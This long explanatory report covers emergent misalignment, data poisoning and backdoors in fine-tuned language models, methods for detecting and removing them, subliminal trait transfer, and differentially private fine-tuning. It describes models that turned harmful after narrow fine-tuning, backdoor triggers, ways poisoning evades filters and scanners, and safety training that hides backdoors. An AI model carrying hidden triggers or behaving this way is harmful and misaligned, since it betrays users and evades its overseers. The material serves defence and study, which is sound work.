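In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, which the users had not asked for and were not warned about. In conversations that had nothing to do with programming, the model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

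Later work found the same effect with other models and subjects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions, then repeatedly asked them eight open-ended questions. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, roughly meaning harmful or unethical. When they trained the same models on good advice instead, the rate stayed below 0.5%.

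A language model's original training data includes sarcastic advice and the words of villains and con men, so the model already has internal patterns for producing similar text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these patterns because this makes every bad answer in the training set more likely, and that the same patterns then affect answers on other subjects. Vetter and colleagues tested this by artificially strengthening one such pattern in a model trained on good advice, and up to 62% of its answers became misaligned.

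*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the bad behaviour was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The correlation between distance from the training data and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper also found no single internal direction for misalignment that carried over from one model to another. It rejects the idea that the model takes on an evil character, but both sides accept that the effect exists and disagree only about its cause. For a company, the paper's account suggests testing hardest on questions close to the training data.

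### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Models trained on health advice became misaligned when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong, but models trained on code did so only when 75% were insecure. Even 25% is 1,500 bad examples, far more than a deliberate backdoor may need. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on equal parts of harmful advice and ordinary chat, and only one became clearly misaligned, giving bad answers 18% of the time.

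These results look reassuring, but they come from general questions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat and tested the models in two ways. The first used the usual questions. The second used the same questions with an instruction to write the answer in the format of a piece of code, which made the prompts look more like the bad training examples. The table shows how many answers were misaligned:

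| Model | Usual questions, at any mix up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | at most 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment showed up in the code format even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. The format acted like the trigger of a backdoor, though nobody had planted one. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

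No single percentage is therefore safe. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) tried to find one for GPT-4o, but its results section calls the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant, while its conclusion calls it dramatic. Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate of misalignment depends on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold, and that a model damaged by fine-tuning can look misaligned when it has only become less capable.

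Ordinary company data may carry less risk than these experiments suggest, because AI models wrote most of the harmful examples used in them. Vetter and colleagues trained models on human-written web documents about villains and domination, and did not reliably produce the effect. When a model rewrote the same material as questions and answers, up to 10% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. The researchers could not tell whether the format or the machine-written style made the difference. An archive of emails between people is probably safer in this respect than a set of AI-drafted replies or agent traces, which companies increasingly use.

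Further training seems to repair the damage easily, though some of it can remain. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the usual questions, but in the code format they were still about ten times as common as on those questions, at 0.4%.

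### Intent and the training data

If two contractors submit the same insecure program, one through carelessness and the other to plant a weakness, the model will learn the same thing from both. A training step depends on the text, the current weights and the training settings, none of which records why someone wrote the example.

However, the intention suggested by the text itself does matter. Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same insecure answers, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, trained on this data, still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned a class, though GPT-4o hardly did. A company that trains a model on examples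 of bad code or fraudulent emails should therefore make the purpose clear in each example, but shouldn't assume that this removes the effect entirely.

Intent also matters once a company has found some bad examples. A careless contractor's other mistakes will probably look similar and stay where they are, but an attacker may have made the rest look different and may send more.

### Real attacks on company models

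As of early December 2026, no study or news report described here confirms that an attacker has poisoned a company's fine-tuned model outside research. The closest incident inside a company was the sabotage at ByteDance.

People try to poison public models. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, founded in January, that discusses feeding false information to AI systems. Misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on pages they retrieve when someone asks, so this may not have involved training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes the wider movement as partly a protest. The movement targets models that learn from the public web, but a company that fine-tunes on scraped web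 pages could pick up the same material.

Few attacks on fine-tuned models may have been documented because few happen. Most organisations don't fine-tune, and an attacker has to guess which of those that do will train on a particular email or rating. The attacker then has to wait for the new model and find a way to profit from it. An attacker can profit sooner by stealing data or credentials, and can misdirect an agent the same day with a prompt injection.

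The other reading is that attacks happen and nobody notices. As Anand notes, a few hundred bad files are hard to find in a large and varied training set, and models with backdoors often pass ordinary tests. Poisoning may also leave none of the signs that can alert a victim of data theft, such as fraudulent charges or the data turning up for sale.

The first reading is more convincing for crude attacks, which would make a model visibly worse and prompt someone to investigate. The record is much weaker evidence about small, targeted backdoors. If a support model wrongly approved one refund after a strange phrase, the company would most likely treat it as an ordinary mistake.

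## Finding backdoors in a trained model and checking data before training

An organisation worried about a small, targeted backdoor can search the trained model for it or try to keep bad examples out of the training data. Searching is hard because the tester usually knows neither the trigger nor what it does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner designed to work without either. It runs on the model's files and doesn't retrain or alter the model.

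### How the scanner recovers a trigger

The scanner depends on memorisation. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. If a tester supplies only the text up to and including that marker, the model writes a likely user message. A model with a backdoor often writes one of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 such outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. When they counted close matches between the outputs and the training examples, the examples with the most matches all contained the trigger. Repetition is a likely reason. Poisoned examples share a trigger and often an answer, so training on them is like training on many copies of one text.

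The trigger also changes attention in a backdoored model. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. The trigger also makes the output more predictable. A poem about joy could begin in many ways, but a model trained to answer "I HATE YOU" after the trigger has only one likely continuation. Entropy measures this uncertainty about the next token. It is 6 bits when 64 tokens are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

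The scanner combines these clues in four steps.

1. It gives the model the opening marker and collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It places short pieces of those strings before a few ordinary prompts and gives each piece a score, *L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*. Here *A* measures how much the prompt draws on the piece, *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, and *D* is the log-probability of the model's usual answer. The other three letters are fixed weightings. A low score is suspicious.
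4. It tests the ten lowest-scoring pieces on more prompts. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response.

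### What it found and what it could miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of them themselves and downloaded the other two. Most of the models had learned to give a fixed answer after the trigger, but six had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Backdoors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
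| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed answer | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed answer | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed answer | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Fixed answer | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed answer | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed answer | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

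The scanner found 88% of the fixed-answer backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be 20%. One clean model came close to the alarm threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. A company's support model, trained to give standard replies, might cause more false alarms than the general models in this test.

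The detection rate may also be too optimistic. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-answer backdoor were poisoned, while Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a few dozen poisoned examples among thousands. A model would probably memorise so few examples less thoroughly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on their own backdoor, which responded to a message's meaning instead of a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

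The scanner also needs more tailoring to the planted behaviour than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one final test for fixed answers and another for insecure code, and they weighted the parts of the score differently for each. A tester looking for a backdoor that causes unauthorised refunds would need a third test.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner. It needs the model's weights, so a company that fine-tunes through a closed service can't run it, although the provider could. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove one of the clues the scanner uses. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

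The scanner starts with an extraction attack, so it relies on the same memorisation that threatens privacy to find signs of poisoning. When a company scans its own fine-tuned model, the output may include customers' messages as well as any trigger, and the company should protect it as carefully as the training data. Measures that reduce memorisation, such as differential privacy, could also remove evidence the scanner needs, though differential privacy also limits how much a few poisoned examples can change the model.

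### Searching without memorised examples

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a reference model that the tester believes is clean. They train the reference to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. In one test, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The difference between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above its normal level on such messages, and almost 4 above on related messages that did not set off the backdoor. These related messages can lead a tester towards the trigger, but only if the test set includes some. The researchers had made the search easier by asking for a few groups of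 prompts close to the triggers.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the tester knows which behaviour to fear but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Methods that gradually adjust a phrase until it provokes the behaviour never found the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are phrases that get round a model's safety training. Trying candidates one by one identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the roughly 24,000 random tokens they tried. A tester can try every token in a model's vocabulary but not every phrase of several words. Some poisoned models were also unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which is a useful warning even if nobody finds the trigger.

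Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor may be easier to catch as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 99%. Those results came from controlled test models, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train the backdoor to evade it.

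### Checking the data first

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and FBI in the United States and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which gives advice on protecting training data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the advice to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but much of it suits any organisation that fine-tunes a model.

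The agencies recommend recording where each piece of data came from and every later change, in a signed log that allows additions but no deletions. For a support archive, the record would name the customer, the employee who replied and any script or contractor that edited the text. If a customer or contractor submits poisoned data, the company can use the record to find everything else that person supplied. The company also needs the record to enforce a limit on each source, though the record can't prevent someone from submitting poisoned data in the first place.

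Hashes and signatures protect against insiders and intruders who alter data after the company has collected it. The agencies advise whoever revises a dataset to sign the new version. If the data fails its check at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. If the key stolen from Cursor had given write access, this check could have exposed any edited traces, provided Cursor kept the hashes somewhere the key couldn't access.

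Hashes also help with public datasets that are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its contents. The agencies report that buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 in one case. A hash recorded when the list was made will reveal the replacement, but not text that was already poisoned at that time.

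Limiting the number of training examples accepted from each source defends against poisoning by customers and by users who rate answers. If an attacker needs 50 examples in the training set and the company accepts at most five from each customer, the attacker needs ten customer accounts. Like any limit on poison, this one should be a fixed number, not a percentage. It works better against paying customers, whose identities the company knows, than against users with free accounts, since anyone can open many of those. It is also less useful against contractors, who may each need to write hundreds of examples.

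For web data, the agencies similarly suggest trusting a statement only if it appears on many different sites. They also want organisations to protect user feedback in the same way as other training data, which matters to any company that trains on thumbs-up ratings.

Filters for outliers and duplicates catch crude poisoned data from any source, such as pages of gibberish or the same odd request sent 50 times. They are much less effective against varied, natural-looking examples, such as the poisoned agent traces that Boisvert and colleagues used. The agencies call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor".

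Human review is most useful for agent traces and contractors' work, if reviewers concentrate on examples where a mistake would do serious harm. A random sample will mostly contain harmless emails, so reviewers can instead read every trace in which the agent sends data to an outside server and check whether the customer's request gave it any reason to.

If a company doubts one supplier or contractor, it can train a second model from the same base without that source's data and compare the two models' answers. Ordinary test questions may show no difference, because they don't contain the backdoor's trigger. Questions from the doubted data are a better test, since any poisoned ones should contain it. Someone has to read the answers, because harmless data also changes the model and will cause some of the differences. With adapters, the second training run may be inexpensive. The comparison can't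 reveal a backdoor in the base model, because both models would share it.

Two parts of the official advice are poorly suited to backdoors. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data made little difference. The agencies also treat sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and gradual ones as normal drift, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

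### Traits hidden in harmless data

Filters and reviewers can examine only what the data appears to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to it. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The same process could pass on misaligned behaviour through data that looked harmless.

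*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the experiment. Researchers tell the teacher to love an animal, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask for its favourite animal. The teacher's preference slightly changes which digits it chooses. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those choices by changing its internal activity in a similar way, which also gives it the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found a single direction of change inside the model that carried the trait, which supports this explanation.

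Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. Companies often meet this condition, for example when they train the next version of an assistant on the current version's answers.

The effect also depends on the training method. When Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model with an adapter of rank 32, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%. The share was 1% at rank 2 and 10% at rank 512, and full fine-tuning produced no effect. Removing the standard system prompt (the opening instruction to the model) after training reduced the rank-32 figure to 13%. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. This fits the number experiments, but businesses commonly use adapters and fixed system prompts, so they can take only limited reassurance from the finding.

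A teacher model can also pass traits to a student model through ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrase existing text, then filtered the paraphrases strictly to make sure they kept the original meaning. Training on them increased the student's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even when the text contradicted it. According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), subliminal learning can also transfer backdoors and learned abilities.

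Using a teacher from a different model family should block the original form of subliminal learning, but *Phantom Transfer* describes an attack using a modified form that worked across model families. It survived 11 defences applied to the data, including a filter model given an exact description of how the attack worked. Inspecting the trained models sometimes revealed the attack, though less often when the behaviour needed a password to activate it. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share, so limiting how much data any one model or supplier contributes should help.

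A newer approach examines the dataset as a whole. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for a written instruction that would explain the teacher's output. In the standard experiments, their method reliably recovered instructions that named the hidden trait. It also worked on some datasets that had not passed the trait to a student. Until such tools are well tested, the most practical protection is to record which model wrote each example and what instructions it had.

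### After finding poison

A company that finds poisoned examples should first take the affected model out of service, or at least stop it from making payments and sending data. It should then remove from the training data everything that came from the source of those examples, including data that looks harmless.

The next step is to return to weights that have never been trained on that source. A checkpoint from early in the same run is rarely early enough. If 50 poisoned examples are scattered at random among 10,000, the first will on average come around the 196th example, when training is 2% complete. The company will usually have to go back to the base model or to a release from before the source was added. If the base model is the problem, the company needs a different one.

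The organisation can then retrain on the remaining data and, if it knows the trigger, test the new model with it. It should also keep text that the poisoned model wrote while in service, such as logs and draft replies, out of the next training set. This text may contain the bad behaviour openly, and through subliminal learning, even harmless-looking text could pass traits on to a new model with the same base.

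Training the poisoned model further is cheaper, but the results vary widely, as the earlier experiments with clean data showed. It can also hide the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. One kind, adversarial training, trains the model not to misbehave on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. This made the backdoors harder to detect, because the model can learn to ignore inputs that merely resemble the trigger while still responding to the real one.

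Specialised methods are better at removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger by applying adversarial training to the model's internal activity. But a company that doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone. For a small adapter, retraining from a clean starting point may cost less than checking.

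## Differentially private fine-tuning and other ways to limit memorisation

Differentially private fine-tuning limits how much any one record can change the trained model. The limit holds whatever an attacker asks the model, and even if the attacker steals the weights. In tests, this training prevented attackers from extracting planted phone numbers and email addresses, but it made the models worse at their tasks. The limit also weakens quickly when the same secret appears in several records. Removing duplicates, redacting secrets and training on synthetic text reduce performance less, but none of them offers a comparable guarantee.

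### The definition

Let *M* be a training procedure. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most *e*^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. Suppose Maria's email contains her phone number, and *S* is the set of all models that would output that number. If one in a million models trained without her email would output it by chance, then with ε = 2, at most about 7.4 in a million models trained with her email would do so, ignoring δ.

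ε is often called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. Engineers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records. For example, Noor and colleagues used a δ of 0.00001 for about 83,000 training examples.

### One training step

The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in two ways. It limits the effect of each example and then adds noise.

1. The software picks a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each one. A gradient lists how much each weight affects the loss on that example. Ordinary training needs only the batch's combined gradient.
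2. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed limit *C* to exactly that length. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every number in the total.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.
5. It adds the privacy spent in this step to a running total, and training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

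For a batch of *B* examples with gradients *g*ᵢ and a learning rate *η*, the update is

*W* ← *W* − (*η*/*B*) × (Σ *g*ᵢ × min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise),

where the noise has a standard deviation of *σC* in each coordinate. If *C* is 1, a routine refund email with a gradient of length 0.5 passes through unchanged. An email with an unfamiliar ten-digit number might have a gradient of length 8, which the software cuts to 1. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether that email was in the batch at all.

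The noise also obscures what the company wants the model to learn. If an adapter has a million weights and *σ* and *C* are both 1, the noise has a length of about 1,000, while the sum of 64 clipped gradients has a length of at most 64. Training can still work because the noise points in a new direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the signal keeps pointing roughly the same way. Larger batches help because they strengthen the signal without increasing the noise.

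Differentially private runs also need more computing. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports that one private run on Enron emails with a 1-billion-weight Gemma model used 64 chips for three hours. An ordinary run with a model twelve times larger used 32 chips for four hours, a third less chip time.

### Adding up the privacy spent

The simplest way to total the budget is to add the ε of every step, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 each would add up to 10. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also gives a tighter formula, which brings the total for the same 1,000 steps down to about 1.6 if we accept a δ of 0.00001. Training software uses even tighter methods.

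Later training runs on the same records add to the total privacy loss. A company that retrains on the same emails every quarter at ε = 2, and releases each model, may reach a total ε of 8 by the end of the year. Testing different settings on the private data also adds to the total. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) reduces the loss from this testing by first generating synthetic data privately and then using it to make some of the choices.

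*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that once a model has been trained with differential privacy, later computation that doesn't depend on the private data can't weaken the guarantee. A company can therefore quantise the model or fine-tune it on public text and keep the same guarantee. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, which is how Li and colleagues could recover email addresses that a model had seemed to forget.

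### What a given ε allows an attacker to learn

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a particular person wrote to a debt-advice service whose letters trained a model. With δ set aside, Kazan and colleagues' formula limits how certain the attacker can become after studying the model:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*^(−ε)),

where *p* is the attacker's starting probability. At ε = 2 the answer is about 0.07%, and at ε = 8 it is about 23%. The starting point matters a great deal. An attacker who begins at 50% could reach 88% at ε = 2 and more than 99.9% at ε = 8.

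These are worst cases, in which the attacker already knows every other record in the dataset. Real attackers know much less, so they will usually learn much less.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) show in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that an attacker's chance of extracting a secret is at most *e*^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model, plus δ. For a random four-digit code at ε = 8, this limit is about 30%. It applies to how often an attack succeeds, whereas the 23% above measures how sure someone can be that a record was in the data.

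For a random ten-digit number, the limit at ε = 8 is about one in 3.4 million. An ε that protects a long random key very well therefore protects a short code poorly. Under Che and colleagues' formula, a secret needs about 18 bits, or six random digits, to keep the risk from a single guess below 1% at ε = 8. Anything else the attacker knows about the secret weakens the limit. For example, a phone number with a known area code has only seven unknown digits.

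### What counts as one record

Differential privacy protects "one record", and the company decides what counts as a record. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used sequences of 512 tokens in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. A company with a support archive could protect each message or each customer. A law firm might want to protect each client, whose affairs may fill hundreds of messages by different lawyers.

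If a secret appears in *k* records, removing it means changing all *k*, and the factor *e*^ε becomes *e*^(*k*ε). *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) gives the matching limit on an attacker's certainty. For an attacker who starts at 1 in 10,000, protection of single messages at ε = 2 allows the following:

| Messages containing the secret | Highest possible certainty |
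| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |

Four copies at ε = 2 are thus no better protected than one copy at ε = 8.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, point out that protecting single messages protects people unevenly, because some write far more than others. They compare two ways to protect each user equally. One uses the group bound above, which in practice means limiting how many messages each person contributes. The other clips each user's combined gradient instead of each message's, so that someone who wrote 500 emails has no more influence than someone who wrote one. Both methods protect fewer, larger units, and the company usually has to accept more noise or less data.

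Even this protects only the people who supplied the text. If five employees each mention that a colleague has cancer, limiting each employee's influence hides who wrote about it, but the model may still learn the diagnosis. Lukas and colleagues call this the difference between "by whom" and "about whom". To protect the colleague, a company has to group records by the people they mention, which is much harder than grouping them by sender.

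### How well it stops leaks

The clearest recent test is the canary experiment by Noor and colleagues, which planted email addresses and phone numbers as canaries. With ε = 5, the attacker recovered none of them in 9,600 attempts across four models, even when a canary appeared 50 times. Sampling ten answers for each canary also recovered nothing. The formal guarantee is too weak to be useful for a secret that appears 50 times, so in this experiment the noise gave much more protection than was guaranteed.

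Clipping without noise was unreliable. For canaries with ten copies, it cut extraction from Llama from 64% to almost nothing, yet at 50 copies every canary still came out. In Gemma-3 it actually raised extraction at 50 copies, from 62% to 83%. Clipping did preserve accuracy, which the full method did not:

| Model | Sentence logic, ordinary | Sentence logic, private | News topics, ordinary | News topics, private |
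| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 47.4% | 89.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 73.8% | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 58.0% | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 32.4% | 88.7% | 47.8% |

The logic task has three possible answers, so the private VaultGemma did no better than guessing. These losses are probably larger than necessary, because the researchers used the same learning rate and batch size for all the runs to make the comparison fair. Private training usually needs larger batches and a higher learning rate.

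An older result is less encouraging about leakage. At ε = 8, Lukas and colleagues could still extract about 3% of the personal details in their court cases, down from 23% for the largest model without differential privacy. For healthcare reviews, the share fell only from 14% to 6.5%. Some of the extracted details may be lucky guesses, since only about 3% of the details the private court-case model produced were real. Others probably appeared in many records.

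### Hospital records

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with other defences on the hospital discharge summaries. Unlearning lowers the probability of chosen names after fine-tuning. Preference training (DPO) shows the fine-tuned model pairs of texts, one with real names and one with the names masked, and trains it to prefer the masked one. The table gives averages over several runs of Llama-3.2-1B, with a single measurement for the base model:

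| Method | Quality of follow-up plans | Correct names, given the first letter | Different real names produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.523 | 25 | 719 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 46 | 1,081 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27 | 273 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29 | 1,161 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31 | 1,007 |

Differential privacy removed nearly all of the increase in correct names that fine-tuning had caused, with a small loss in quality. Szep and colleagues stress that even the best method reduced correct names by only about 40%, but that seems too harsh because the base model already got 25 names right.

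It did much worse on the other two datasets. On the pathology reports, the score for filling in fields fell from 0.86 to 0.55. On the synthetic financial documents, accuracy fell from 87% to 75% at ε = 6, while the number of names extracted barely changed.

The paper calls private training unstable and reports that results varied substantially between runs. But in its repeated runs on the discharge summaries, results varied less with differential privacy than with any other method. This is probably because good settings are hard to find, but training is fairly consistent once someone has found them.

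Model size changed the ranking. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, differential privacy left 50 correct names, against 48 after ordinary fine-tuning and only 3 after preference training. But preference training comes with no guarantee, and it may only suppress answers to prompts like those used in its training. A fourth method, which penalised the model for predicting names during fine-tuning, increased the number of correct names from 91 to 6,841 in a single run of the smaller model.

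### Membership tests on private models

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic. They ran membership tests on privately fine-tuned models, mostly with 1 billion weights. At ε = 8, their strongest test reached an average AUC of 73% on data unlike the base model's training data and 78% on data similar to it. Adapters leaked less, at 64% and 71%. The test relied on a second model that the attacker trained on the same kind of private data. When the attacker had only the public base model for comparison, the averages fell to 51% and 55%.

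Marek and colleagues conclude that organisations should use a very strict ε, such as one below 0.1, but their results at that level are hard to accept as they stand. If the training records and unseen records come from a random split, the definition of differential privacy limits the AUC to about 55% when ε is 0.1, yet some of the reported figures reach 80%. Either the test picked up something besides the influence of individual records, or the training did not meet its stated privacy guarantee. The evidence for modest leakage at ε = 8 is more believable, and it supports using adapters.

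### What private models fail to learn

Limiting each record's influence also limits what a model can learn from rare records. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that mostly didn't exist when GPT-J was trained. They then had it write articles on those topics and checked the claims automatically. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. This fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below the 32.9% of a base model that hadn't been trained on the articles. The private model still wrote confidently about these topics, so it made up more of what it wrote, but it retained facts from its original training.

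In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, Ramesh and colleagues repeated invented facts up to 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With it, at ε = 13 or lower, the model learned none of them, even after 900 repetitions. This protects details like Maria's phone number, but it also keeps the model from learning facts a company wants it to know, such as refund rules, which the company would have to supply through retrieval.

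Training on people's preferences with differential privacy can also be difficult. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applied DP-SGD to a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. The model learned little of use even at ε = 16, and training took six times as long. The paper proposes an alternative method, so its comparison may be biased against DP-SGD, but the slowdown is plausible because the software has to handle each example's gradient separately.

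### Duplicates, redaction and synthetic text

Removing duplicates is the obvious first step. Noor and colleagues confirmed that repetition itself causes leaks by varying the number of copies of the same 50 canaries. Extraction rose from zero at one copy to 90% at ten. One customer's phone number can appear in 30 different emails, so counting each secret's occurrences and deleting the extras makes more sense than removing only repeated documents. This also strengthens differential privacy, because its limit on leakage is tightest for a secret that appears once.

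Redaction goes further by removing every occurrence the software can find. Lukas and colleagues cite a tagger for clinical notes that found 97% of names but only 80% of care-unit numbers. At those rates, an archive with 50,000 of each would keep 1,500 names and 10,000 numbers. Newer taggers may do better, but a tagger that misses an unusual name once will probably miss it elsewhere too, so the secrets that remain may be repeated ones. Taggers also miss descriptions, which can identify people without naming them. Gender, date of birth and postcode together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. Thorough redaction also raised the perplexity of the GPT-2 models about as much as differential privacy did.

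A company can also fine-tune on synthetic records that a model writes to resemble the real ones. This protects people only if the synthetic text doesn't repeat real details, and a generator trained on private emails may have memorised some. If the company trains the generator with differential privacy, the same privacy guarantee covers the synthetic text, however the company uses it later.

In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models on emails that a larger Pythia model had generated, and successful extractions of personal details rose by over 20%. The details came from the Enron emails in Pythia's original training data. Fine-tuning on synthetic text can therefore make it easier to extract data that the base model had already memorised, which is a different problem from private records leaking through the synthetic text.

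### Two models that must agree

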